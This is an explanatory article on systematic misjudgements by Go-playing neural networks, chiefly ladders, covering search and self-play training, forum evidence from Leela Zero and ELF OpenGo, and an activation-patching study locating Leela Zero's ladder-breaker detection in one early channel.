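# Ladders, capturing races and perturbed positions: blind spots of Go value networks

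## How does a Go program choose a move, and what is a blind spot?

Go is a two-player board game that computer programs have played better than any human for about ten years. The strongest programs all combine a neural network with a search. The network takes a position, estimates who will win, and rates every possible move. The search explores sequences of future moves and applies the network to the positions where they end. On average, this combination is far stronger than the best professionals, but the network has blind spots, which are kinds of position that it misjudges and a competent amateur reads correctly. The search does not always correct these errors.

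### The rules

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, and Black goes first. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it along the grid lines (diagonals do not count), so a lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by occupying its last liberty, and its stones come off the board. A group with a single liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

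A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured. An eye is an empty point that a group completely surrounds. An enemy stone placed there has no liberties of its own, so most rule sets allow the move only if it captures something. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then capture the group by playing in the eye. This fails against two eyes, because the opponent would have to fill each of them last. A group that cannot make two eyes usually dies, unless it first captures some of the stones around it.

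Another rule prevents endless repetition. A stone can capture a single enemy stone and be in atari itself, so that the opponent could take it straight back and restore the earlier position. Players call this a ko. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so the opponent must play elsewhere for at least one turn. A broader version, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

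The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese scoring, each player gets a point for every position they occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, for moving second (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). A player has up to 362 options on a turn (361 points and the pass), and a game typically lasts hundreds of moves, so no computer can try every possible sequence.

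### The programs

Game programs have long had two parts, which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, calls the search function and the evaluation function. The search function looks ahead, and the evaluation function assigns a number to a position. This scheme worked well in chess decades before it did in Go. The change in Go came with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses a value network to evaluate positions and a policy network to select moves. According to the paper, both networks make the search tree smaller. The value network reduces its depth, because the search can stop and use an estimate instead of playing to the end, and the policy network reduces its breadth, because the search can concentrate on a few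 plausible moves.

AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started from random play, and it beat AlphaGo 100–0 (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*). DeepMind released neither the code nor the networks, so others built open-source versions. Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in 2017, ran on volunteers' computers. Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 graphics processors and won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. David Wu's KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). By the end of a later run, in June 2020, it was also significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best networks, according to the KataGo project's page.

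KataGo is still in training, and volunteers have contributed more than 106 million games since November 2020. According to the KataGo training site, the program switched in summer 2026 from convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, to stronger transformer networks. The first official release with transformers came out on 29 July.

Eight days earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had completed a 2–1 match win over KataGo. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, which 羊城晚报 valued at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Even so, most insiders had expected Shin to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and no professional had previously beaten KataGo in an official game, according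 to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). Shin's strategy was to avoid fights and protect the head start. The match gives some indication of the size of the gap between KataGo and the best human, but very little information about blind spots.

### One visit of the search

The search builds a tree. Its root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each node is the position that results. For every move, the tree stores the prior (the probability the policy network gave it), the number of visits so far, and the average value of the positions searched after it.

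A visit is one pass down this tree. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of a chess program that uses the same algorithm, breaks it into three steps:

1. Starting at the root, the search picks a move by a fixed rule, then picks a reply by the same rule, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates that new position once. The value network supplies an estimate of the result, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves that could follow.
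3. The estimate travels back up the path. Every node on the way adds one to its visit count and updates its average.

When the budget of visits runs out, the program normally plays the move at the root with the most visits. Budgets vary widely; ELF OpenGo made 1,600 visits a move in its standard tests and about 80,000 against the professionals.

Everything therefore hangs on the rule in step 1. Wu gives KataGo's version as follows. At each node the search takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

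$$PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average value the search has found so far after move $c$, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. $P(c)$ is the prior, and $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$ so far. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all the moves $c'$ at that node. The constant 1.1 sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus that is large for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the move itself is visited more.

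An untried move has no average yet, so KataGo uses the average of the parent position minus $0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{explored}}}$, where $P_{\text{explored}}$ is the sum of the priors of the moves already tried. In effect, the search rates untried moves as somewhat worse than those it has tried.

Suppose, for example, that values run from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win) and that 100 visits have gone to two of three candidate moves. The remaining 4.5% of the prior is spread thinly over the rest of the board.

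| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average $V$ | Exploration bonus | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.181 |
| B | 0.35 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.183 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | −0.105 (presumed) | 0.055 | −0.050 |

The search visits B next. B's average is worse than A's, but B has had few visits for a move with so high a prior. If A and B keep their averages, the search will not try C even once until the total reaches about 1,600 visits.

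Suppose that C is the winning move, but the value network also wrongly evaluates the position after it as −0.3. After one visit, C has a poor average, and the search doesn't visit it again until the total number of visits is close to 22,000. A low prior delays the discovery of a good move, and a wrong value delays it much further. If proving that C works requires searching many moves ahead, the same problem may recur at each step.

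These figures follow from the published rule, and the current program explores more. According to the KataGo release notes for version 1.3, the old setting explored too little in large searches, so the constant now grows with the number of visits. The change begins to matter at around 6,000 visits and added perhaps 100 rating points at 20,000. Since 2022, according to KataGo's *Releases*, the program has also merged move orders that lead to the same position, so it searches that position only once. Ko and superko complicate this, because they can make a move legal after one order and illegal after another.

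### What self-play trains the networks to predict

In self-play the program plays both sides, and its own games become the training material. For each recorded position there are two targets. The policy network has to predict how the search distributed its visits among the moves, which is usually a better guide than the prior that the search started from. The value network has to predict who went on to win. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights and some extra targets, KataGo's training minimises

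$$L = -1.5\,\log q \;-\; \sum_m t(m)\,\log P(m)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the result that actually occurred, so the first term is small when the network was confident and right. In the second term, $t(m)$ is the target for move $m$, derived from the search's visits, and $P(m)$ is the prior that the network gives the move. (In modern programs the policy and value networks are two outputs of a single network, with most of their layers in common.)

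The value target is by far the less informative of the two. Each game supplies, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result". KataGo's 19-day run yielded about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so about 57 positions shared each result. If a kind of fight decides one game in 100,000, the whole run would contain about 42 such games, and the label in each would record only who won, not which of several fights on the board was responsible. Early examples also dropped out, because training drew on a moving window of recent data that reached about 22 million positions at its largest.

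Wu's partial remedy was to train the network to also predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. If the network is wrong about the lower left corner, this training signal locates the error there, which a win or loss alone would not do. The network therefore learns more from each game, but it still can't learn from games that self-play never produces.

Self-play is also likely to avoid the games that would help. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a doomed group as safe, the rating gives neither side a reason to attack or defend it. The group then survives, and the result confirms the rating. The policy network can fall into a similar loop because a move with a low prior gets few visits, which gives it a low target in the next round of training. Wu saw a version of this in informal tests, where a good move that the search had tried only because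 of random noise could get a bad first evaluation and then be dropped.

KataGo has countermeasures at the root of its training searches. It makes random noise a quarter of each prior, switches off the presumption against untried moves, and guarantees any move that has received a visit a minimum number of visits, $\sqrt{2P(c)\sum N}$. In a search of 1,000 visits, a move with a prior of half a percent is guaranteed about three. Three visits are enough to expose a tactic that works immediately, but they are of little use for one whose point appears thirty moves later, because the noise and the guarantee apply only to the first move of the line.

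### Misreadings, blind spots and errors that survive search

Every network misjudges some positions. An error is isolated if the network misjudges one position but may still judge similar positions correctly. A blind spot is a systematic error in which the network misjudges a whole kind of position, usually in the same direction, so anyone who has worked out the pattern can construct new examples. Neither kind of error necessarily loses the program the game, since the search may find the right move after a few hundred visits. An error survives search when the program still picks a losing move with at least as many visits as it would have in serious play.

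Establishing any of this requires a source of correct answers more reliable than the program. The best is an exact solver, which computes the true result. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used one for endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small independent areas. In 22 classic problems, each a win for White by half a point with perfect play, the policy output of a strong KataGo network picked a winning move 58% of the time without search. A very small search of 100 visits raised this to 74%, removing more than a third of the errors.

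The strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined as the search budget doubled repeatedly to 102,400 visits. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo's search was still focused almost entirely on a losing move after 25,600 visits, so searching had not corrected the error. Husna and Müller also found that mistakes were concentrated in endgames with long corridors of similar value, where the network had not learned which corridor is worth slightly more. This pattern suggests a blind spot. The puzzles are few and deliberately hard, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary games. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of matches against the solver that started from a larger and easier set of endgames.

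Exact solvers exist only for small boards and specially structured endgames. Elsewhere, the practical way to check a network's evaluation is to compare it with a stronger search, either by giving the same program many more visits or by searching from a few moves later, when the consequences are closer. Tian and colleagues noticed sudden drops in ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances during games against professionals, which revealed weaknesses, including ladders. A ladder is a capture by repeated atari that runs diagonally across the board. Developers can also use such errors as training data. KataGo's *Extra Networks* include one for the 9-by-9 board, trained partly on large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged.

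This method can fail because the longer search still relies on the network being tested. In another of Husna and Müller's puzzles, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move as the search continued. Treating the longest search as correct would have meant marking the winning move as a mistake.

The remaining option is human verification. Although these programs on average play far better than any human, people can check their judgement where the play is forced. If each move threatens an immediate capture and allows only one sensible reply, an amateur can follow the line for forty moves without fine judgement, and a sceptic can play it out on a board. People can also count the liberties of two groups that are trying to capture each other, as long as the count is simple. Human verification does not work for a general impression of who is ahead, where a human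 who disagrees with KataGo is probably mistaken.

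## Why did self-taught Go networks misread ladders?

Programs that taught themselves Go from the rules alone learned to read ladders late and never quite reliably, even after they could beat professionals. A ladder is a forced fight that an amateur can check by hand, and beginners learn to read them early.

### A ladder, move by move

The diagram shows the lower left part of a 19-by-19 board. X is a Black stone and each O is a White stone. The numbers are moves, odd for White and even for Black.

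```
    A B C D E F G H J
8   . . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . 7 . . . .
6   . . . 3 6 8 9 . .
5   . . O 2 4 5 . . .
4   . . O X 1 . . . .
3   . . . O . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . . . . . .
```

The Black stone at D4 starts with two liberties, E4 and D5. White plays E4, which is atari. Black extends to D5, and the two connected stones again have two liberties, D6 and E5. White plays D6, which is atari again, and Black extends to E5. The group never has more than two liberties, and White removes one each turn. Every four moves, the front of the group advances one column to the right and one row up.

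White must give each atari from the correct side. If White played move 3 at E5 instead of D6, Black would extend to D6 and have three liberties, so White could not give atari on the next move. Black has no choice of move, because extending is the only way to gain a liberty.

If Black keeps running on an otherwise empty board, the group reaches the far edge, where an extension no longer gains a second liberty, and White captures 30 stones on move 59. Black does much better to give up the stone at D4 and play elsewhere.

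Adding one Black stone at Q16, near the opposite corner, twelve columns and twelve rows from D4, turns the ladder from a win for White into a disaster. Such a stone is called a ladder breaker. The first 45 moves can be the same as before, but on move 46 Black extends to P16 and connects to the stone at Q16. The group now has three liberties, so White can't give atari and the chase is over. White's 23 chasing stones stand in two diagonal lines without touching one another, and Black has several moves that put two of them in atari at once.

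A breaker can work without standing directly in the group's path. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness* (2018), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, players discussed a shortcut, the "rule of six", under which the stones that matter lie in a diagonal band six points wide. The chased group runs along the band's two middle diagonals, with the chasing stones on the diagonals on either side. A Black stone on either outermost diagonal takes a liberty from a chasing stone, so one of Black's extensions will put the chasing stone in atari and gain time.

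In the example, a Black stone on any of the six points from N16 to S16 breaks the ladder, but one on M16 or T16 has no effect. Moving a stone by one point, at the other end of the board from the fight, can therefore decide the game.

People cope with this because nothing between the two ends requires judgement. They can trace the diagonal with a finger and look for the first stone in the band, or read the moves out one at a time, as one 4-dan amateur in the same thread preferred to do. The task is harder for a network that evaluates the position without search, because its output for the lower left corner has to depend on the exact location of a stone in the upper right, whereas most Go tactics depend on nearby stones.

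### The late learners

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero contains the first well-known remark on the problem. It lists opening play, life and death, ko and capturing races among the ideas that the program discovered for itself, but reports that, surprisingly, the program learned to read ladders only much later in training. The remark is a single sentence with no test to support it, and it gives neither the point in training when this happened nor an error rate. The original AlphaGo had avoided the problem because ordinary code computed ladder outcomes and passed them to the network, as KataGo's code later did. DeepMind dropped this input from AlphaGo Zero to show that the program could learn without it.

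Tian and colleagues tried to measure the effect in ELF OpenGo, which follows the same training method. They collected 100 games containing ladders from the Computer Go Server, an online service where they had entered an early version of their program. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder and made eight equivalent versions by rotation and reflection, for 800 positions in all. They used this set to test networks from successive stages of training, at 1,600 and 6,400 visits per move, and plotted the rate of "mistake moves".

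The appendix on the data set does not define what counts as a mistake, and the paper plots the mistake rates as curves without giving numbers. The positions also come from selected games in which a ladder mattered. The test is therefore better for comparing earlier and later networks than for estimating how often ELF OpenGo misplayed ladders in ordinary games.

Training ran for 1.5 million steps, and after each 500,000 the team cut the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network, to a tenth of its previous value. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, but it got worse after a cut and then recovered. The rate of mistakes fluctuated widely throughout, and the program still made them late in training.

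The network's agreement with the moves of human professionals settled much sooner, levelling off at about 46% after 125,000 steps, roughly 8% of the way through training. The program's overall strength also fluctuated during training, and cutting the learning rate did not reduce this, so some of the fluctuation in ladders may be part of a wider instability. But if the network had found a general method for ladders by the middle of training, a smaller learning rate should not have made it temporarily lose that method. The paper does not explain the setbacks.

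Increasing the visits from 1,600 to 6,400 generally improved ladder play but did not eliminate the mistakes, since a search can prove a ladder only by finding a long series of correct moves. The paper shows one failure in which ELF OpenGo, playing Black, started a ladder that did not work. Alongside the paper, Facebook AI Research (2019) published a similar example in which Black chases and White escapes.

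### What players saw in Leela Zero

The evidence from Leela Zero's play is mainly players' reports. The earliest are in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), another thread on Life in 19x19, and date from the first days of January. The network then had only five residual blocks (the repeated units these networks are built from), although an even older version already held a 4-dan amateur rating on the Fox Go server.

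One participant had found a game between two Leela Zero networks in which one appeared to play a ladder breaker, and took it as a sign of progress. A 5-dan amateur answered that the move did not break the ladder. The ladder was only about eight points long. Uberdude, a British 4-dan, inferred that the networks had learned to place stones in a ladder's path but did not read whether those stones worked. On 9 January, Uberdude posted a game in which Leela Zero had got into trouble with a ladder against a human on the Online Go Server.

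Players continued to report ladder mistakes as networks grew larger. On 4 August 2018, a contributor to *Deep learning and ladder blindness* wrote that it was very easy to lure Leela Zero into a bad ladder through a common opening sequence that begins with a corner invasion. A player in *Leela Zero progress thread* thought the program was mostly superhuman by then, but added that ladders sometimes "still ruin the day", even for networks with 40 blocks. A user in *On the accuracy of winrates*, who ran the program at ten seconds a move on an Android device, had seen enough failed ladders to want built-in ladder reading. In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, a player running the program against human opponents described giving it extra time whenever it looked about to blunder a ladder.

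In February 2019, Uberdude used Leela Zero's search to test two generations of ELF OpenGo's network on one of ELF OpenGo's games against professionals. Uberdude reported in *Elf OpenGo paper released* that with the older network, the search favoured running out of a ladder that worked, the mistake that loses 30 stones in the example above. With the newer network, the search briefly favoured the same move but rejected it after a few thousand visits.

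These posts show that the failures occurred against people as well as in self-play, and that they persisted as the networks grew. They don't establish how many games Leela Zero lost to humans because of ladders, because they describe the errors but not the final results. Players also have more reason to post a blunder than a ladder the program read correctly. During the same period Leela Zero was beating strong opponents, including the professional Hajin Lee on 15 March 2018, when it used four graphics cards and about ten seconds a move, according to Bonobo's (2018) thread *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS*.

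### Could the network reach across the board?

Players' first suspicion was that information could not travel far enough. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters computes each point's new value from that point and its eight neighbours, so information moves at most one point per layer in any direction, diagonals included. A residual block contains two such layers and carries information two points. With one more layer at the input, a network of $B$ blocks has a reach of

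$$R = 1 + 2B$$

Five blocks therefore give a reach of 11 points and six blocks give 13. The ladder breaker in the example is 12 points from D4, so six blocks can reach it but five can't. Wu did this calculation in *Leela Zero Stuck* and concluded that six blocks were in theory barely enough for some ladders across the board, though learning to read them would be hard with so little margin. No two points on a 19-by-19 board are more than 18 apart, so nine blocks are enough to connect any two. ELF OpenGo had 20 blocks and a reach of 41.

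The limit is less strict than the formula suggests, even for small networks. In a comment quoted in the same thread, Gian-Carlo Pascutto pointed out that signals from both ends of the board can meet in the middle, and that the last layers of Leela Zero's network connect all the points at once. Wu doubted that those layers helped much with ladders, because the policy side passed all its information through only two channels.

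*How LZ reads out ladders*, by the player xela, provides a direct check by testing seven Leela Zero networks on two positions with White to move. In both, White can start a ladder that runs from the lower left towards the upper right. In the first position, the ladder works and White must start it. In the second, Black stones in the upper right break the ladder, so starting it is a mistake. The table gives each network's prior for starting the ladder in each position and its choice in the second position after 2,000 visits. The reach is calculated from the formula.

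| Network | Blocks | Reach | Prior, ladder works | Prior, ladder broken | Starts the broken ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 11 | 28% | 29% | No |
| 57 | 5 | 11 | 54% | 57% | No |
| 91 | 6 | 13 | 53% | 54% | No |
| 116 | 10 | 21 | 50% | 47% | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 31 | 88% | 93% | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 41 | 78% | 82% | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 81 | 97% | 3% | No |

In the first six networks, the prior was practically the same whether or not the ladder worked. Three of the six had a reach greater than the width of the board, so the stones in the upper right could have influenced the prior, but they had almost no effect. Limited reach may have held back the five-block networks, but it can't explain why a network with 20 blocks failed.

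The small networks instead avoided the broken ladder by reading it out, because their priors left enough alternatives open to the search. Network 57 abandoned the ladder after a little over 500 visits. In network 116, the prior for Black's escape was only 6%, so the escape received 34 visits. The search followed the ladder partway up the board and stopped before reaching the breaker, at a position the network rated 79% for White. The policy had become selective enough to cut the reading short before the networks could judge the ladder's result without reading it out.

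Small networks did not do better on every test. Network 45 failed the easier one, in which the ladder works and White only has to start it. Even when xela let it run for a million visits, about 968,000 went to a wrong move and fewer than 14,000 to the ladder.

Network 258's prior fell from 97% to 3% between the two positions, so it appears to have learned the distinction. But the positions differ by more than a single breaker, because the stones in all three other corners have changed colour. Uberdude suggested in the same thread that the network might just associate a Black stone in the upper right with a bad ladder for White, and proposed testing this by shifting the stone one point at a time. If the network reads ladders, its evaluation should change exactly at the edge of the six-point band.

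Another player in the thread, Dave Sigaty, found a position that a later network, number 266, misread. White had started the working ladder, and Black had answered with a ladder breaker at the far end. White needed to capture the stone in the ladder at once, but the search chose a local reply to the breaker. After 1.3 million visits, it had examined Black's escape only three times. When Sigaty played the escape, White's estimated chances dropped within about 2,000 visits. So a network could judge a ladder correctly in one position while its search overlooked the same ladder two moves later.

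### Memorised ladders

Tian and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks "resort to memorizing specific situations" because they lack the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Facebook AI Research made the idea more testable by suggesting that the network probably learns ladders by brute force, so each additional length requires more training. A person who understands a five-step ladder can follow a fifteen-step one because the procedure is the same.

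Two observations fit this account. The false ladder breaker in Leela Zero's game looked like a real one but did not work, as might happen if the network had copied a shape. Memorised cases would also be easier to disrupt than a general rule, which would fit ELF OpenGo's setbacks after its learning-rate cuts. But neither observation tests the claim about length, and Tian and colleagues did not report error rates separately for short and long ladders. If networks do learn ladders by brute force, one trained on ladders up to a certain length should fail abruptly on slightly longer ones.

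An experiment by Wu counts against the stronger claim that convolutional networks cannot learn the general pattern. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, Wu explained that a network trained on professional games to predict the next move did not have to solve ladders explicitly, so Wu changed the task to marking every stone in an inescapable atari. The network then learned a general solution that worked on long ladders. With only convolutions, it worked over distances close to the theoretical reach. Two things made the problem easier: the inputs included the number of liberties of each group, and the network had only this one task. Even so, the result shows that a convolutional network can represent the solution and that ordinary training can find it when the training target requires it. Finding out whether a network trained by self-play ever learned such a procedure requires examining its internal workings,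 as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* does for Leela Zero.

### Ladders that self-play never finishes

Self-play gives a much weaker training signal than Wu's marked stones, because the value network is trained only on the result of the game. To learn that a breaker twelve points away matters, it needs games in which both sides play the ladder out far enough for the breaker to affect the result. Suppose that early in training each player continues correctly nine times out of ten. After the first atari, the full ladder in the example takes another 58 moves, so the players would complete it about once in 450 attempts ($0.9^{58} \approx 0.002$). In most of the other games, one player abandons the ladder partway and loses for that reason, which teaches the network little about the far corner.

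Self-play can also confirm a shared error about ladders, as it can about doomed groups. If both sides think a broken ladder works, the chased side gives up a stone that could escape, and the chaser profits. Bill Spight, a regular contributor to *Leela Zero Stuck*, called this mutual blindness and noted that two human players with the same blind spot would also have trouble learning from each other.

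One objection in the same thread was that a player who is behind should gamble on an unclear ladder, so self-play should produce some ladders played to the end. It presumably did, which would explain why the programs learned ladders late instead of never. But these gambles are a biased sample. xela noticed that even when a Leela Zero network gave a low prior to running out of a ladder, it usually gave a high prior to continuing once the group had started to run. xela guessed that strong networks rarely run unless the ladder is broken, so in their games a group that has started running normally gets away. A network can predict such games well from the choice to run, without checking the far corner.

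The direction of the error may also depend on a program's history. Another contributor to *Leela Zero Stuck* predicted in January 2018 that networks would first learn to treat every ladder as working, because running from a working ladder loses far more than chasing in a broken one. The high priors of networks 157 and 173 for the broken ladder match this prediction. Uberdude remembered that Leela Zero of that period tended to treat ladders as working and ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as broken. If that is right, the architecture cannot be the whole cause, since both programs used convolutional networks and nearly the same training method. The evidence for ELF OpenGo is mixed. In the professional game it favoured running from a working ladder, which fits Uberdude's impression, but in the paper's example it chased in a broken one, which is the opposite mistake.

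Self-play data is the best-supported explanation for why networks with enough reach still misread ladders. Wu kept the convolutions but changed what the network had to predict, and the resulting network could solve long ladders. Size probably matters too, given the difference between 20 and 40 blocks in xela's test, but network 258 was also a later network with more training, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

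### Twenty wins in spite of the ladders

ELF OpenGo still won all its games against professionals. Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced the victories in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* on 2 May 2018, when Facebook released the code and the trained network. The program played five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The professionals had no time limit and a substantial extra reward for winning, while the program had 50 seconds a move and could not compute during its opponents' turns.

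These games used the early version of the network, which was somewhat weaker than the one in the final ladder tests. Tian and colleagues published its evaluations for eight of the games. They linked sudden drops in some of these evaluations to weaknesses such as ladders, but did not match individual drops to specific ladders. The professionals gained an advantage when the evaluations dropped, but failed to keep it.

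The search was also much larger in the match than in the ladder test, so some of the mistakes might not have occurred there. Where they did, a professional who came out ahead still had to protect the lead for the rest of the game against a program that was better at nearly everything else.

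## What does Leela Zero compute when it judges a ladder?

Leela Zero's later networks can detect a simple ladder breaker without search. Most of this judgement passes through one small part of the network near the input, which seems to check whether a stone stands on the diagonal ahead of the ladder. There is no good evidence that the network plays out the ladder's moves internally. Its judgement is much worse for ladders of some lengths.

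### What the priors contain and what the visits add

xela tested the seven Leela Zero networks from the chased side as well as the chasing side. In the position where the ladder works, White has just given the first atari. Black should give up the stone and play elsewhere. The table gives each network's prior for running and the number of visits, out of 2,000, that the search spent on it.

| Network | Blocks | Prior for running | Visits to running | Runs? |
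|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 60% | 1,977 | Yes |
| 57 | 5 | 31% | 66 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 59% | 189 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 19% | 64 | No |
| 157 | 15 | 1% | 14 | No |
| 173 | 20 | 5% | 29 | No |
| 258 | 40 | – | 0 | No |

Networks 57, 91 and 116 rejected the running move only after reading the ladder to the end. Networks 157 and 173 read a few steps, and network 258 never tried running.

A network that assumed every ladder worked would also do well on this test, so the apparent steady progress from search to immediate judgement may not be real. The middle networks probably did roughly that, since networks 116, 157 and 173 also started the broken ladder. Network 116 even had a higher prior for running from the working ladder (19%) than from the broken one (6%), when it should have been lower.

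The smaller networks needed visits because their value estimates could stay wrong until the ladder was almost over. In one line searched with network 91, White could capture the entire group on the next move, but the network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After the capture, its estimate changed to 100% for White. With enough visits, search could override even a strong prior. Network 57 eventually chose a move with a prior of only 3% over the broken ladder.

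Leela Zero's 40-block networks could also misjudge ladders. In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, Uberdude described a "ladder delusion" in network 198 during a game against the professional Zhao Yifei. Uberdude thought this network was worse at ladders than older 40-block networks, and that a shortage of visits did not fully explain the problem.

### Fifty pairs of boards

Even network 258's success was inconclusive, because xela's two positions also differed in the colours of the corner stones. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (March 2023) avoided this problem by comparing boards that were identical except for one ladder breaker. Du, who did the work during an internship at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the most capable Leela Zero network, which has 40 blocks, and examined only its policy output, without search. KataGo would have been a poor subject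 because ordinary code computes which ladders work and gives the result to its network as input.

Du generated pairs of boards showing the start of the same ladder, one with a breaker and one without. Black was always the chaser and had the move. The locations of the ladder and the breaker varied between pairs. Over 50 pairs, the mean log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%, so the one added stone made the move about twelve times less likely.

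Compared with the forum test, this is much better evidence that the network responds to the breaker itself. But each pair compares a breaker with an empty point, so a network that reacted to any stone in that part of the board would show a similar gap. Uberdude's proposed test of shifting the stone point by point would be stricter.

### Activation patching

To find where the network makes the distinction, Du used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one board to another. Each of the 40 blocks, which Du calls layers and numbers from 0, outputs 256 channels. A channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers, called activations, with one for each point of the board. For a pair of boards, the procedure is:

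1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save the activations.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite the chosen channel in the chosen layers with the saved activations.
3. Let the rest of the network finish the calculation as usual, and record the log probability of the ladder move.

If the channel has nothing to do with breakers, the result is the same as for an ordinary run without a breaker. If the channel carries all the relevant information, the network behaves as though the breaker were there, even though the input doesn't contain it. The share of the effect recovered is

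$$E = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. The shares for different channels need not add up to 100%, because channels interact and some work against others.

Channel 118 alone recovered 79.9% of the effect when Du patched it in layers 0 to 4. Based on the average figures, this lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next highest, channel 244, recovered 15.7%, which would leave the probability at about 27%. Patching channel 118 in five layers changes only 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 layers output.

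The judgement also forms about as early as it can. On Du's example board, information takes at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move, and by layer 4 the activations in channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards. The choice of move forms much later. When Du passed each layer's output straight to the final policy calculation, the result did not closely resemble the network's actual policy until after layer 30. The layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, so the early feature affects the move through later layers.

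### A check of the diagonal

Channel 118 apparently registers a possible ladder breaker whether or not there is a ladder to break. When Du moved one of the chasing stones so that there was no ladder left, the policy output changed completely, but the channel's activations hardly changed. Some other part of the network, which Du did not identify, must detect the ladder and combine that with the information about the breaker.

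Du wanted to know whether the network searches internally. In plots of their activations, a few channels seemed to play out the ladder, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the judgement. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics. The timing of the judgement supports this, because the first five blocks contain only ten convolutional layers, too few to work through dozens of moves one at a time.

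Human players also use the diagonal band as a shortcut, and it gives the right answer on a board with a single breaker. It is less reliable when several stones stand in the band, because their order matters. If the chaser has a stone on the path in front of the breaker, the running group usually gets caught before it reaches the breaker. We can't tell from Du's boards whether the network accounts for the order of the stones.

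By contrast, there is evidence that chess networks look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied activation patching to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, using about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved. Information stored on the destination square of the third move (counting both players' moves) was unusually important for choosing the first. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

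*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found traces of the seventh move, which appeared to be close to the network's limit. Looking ahead that far would cover only the first few steps of a ladder that crosses the whole board, so a Go network would still need a shortcut for the rest. The comparison is loose because this chess network is a transformer and the game is different.

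A network can compute a correct internal feature and still make the wrong decision. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the same chess network ranked the right move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer-looking moves. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

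A late Leela Zero network could in principle fail on a ladder in the same way, if channel 118 detected the breaker but later layers overrode the signal. Du studied a set of boards on which the network was right on average. Repeating the patching on ladders the network misplays would show whether the breaker signal is missing or overridden.

### What stayed unexplained

Du could explain only part of how channel 118 gets its information. Du traced the calculation backwards and found 154 layer-channel combinations that mattered in layers 0 to 3, involving 89 different channels. Together they recovered 31.5% of the effect, about two-fifths of what channel 118 itself recovered. A full map of the ladder judgement would have to cover 10,240 combinations, which Du considered computationally impractical.
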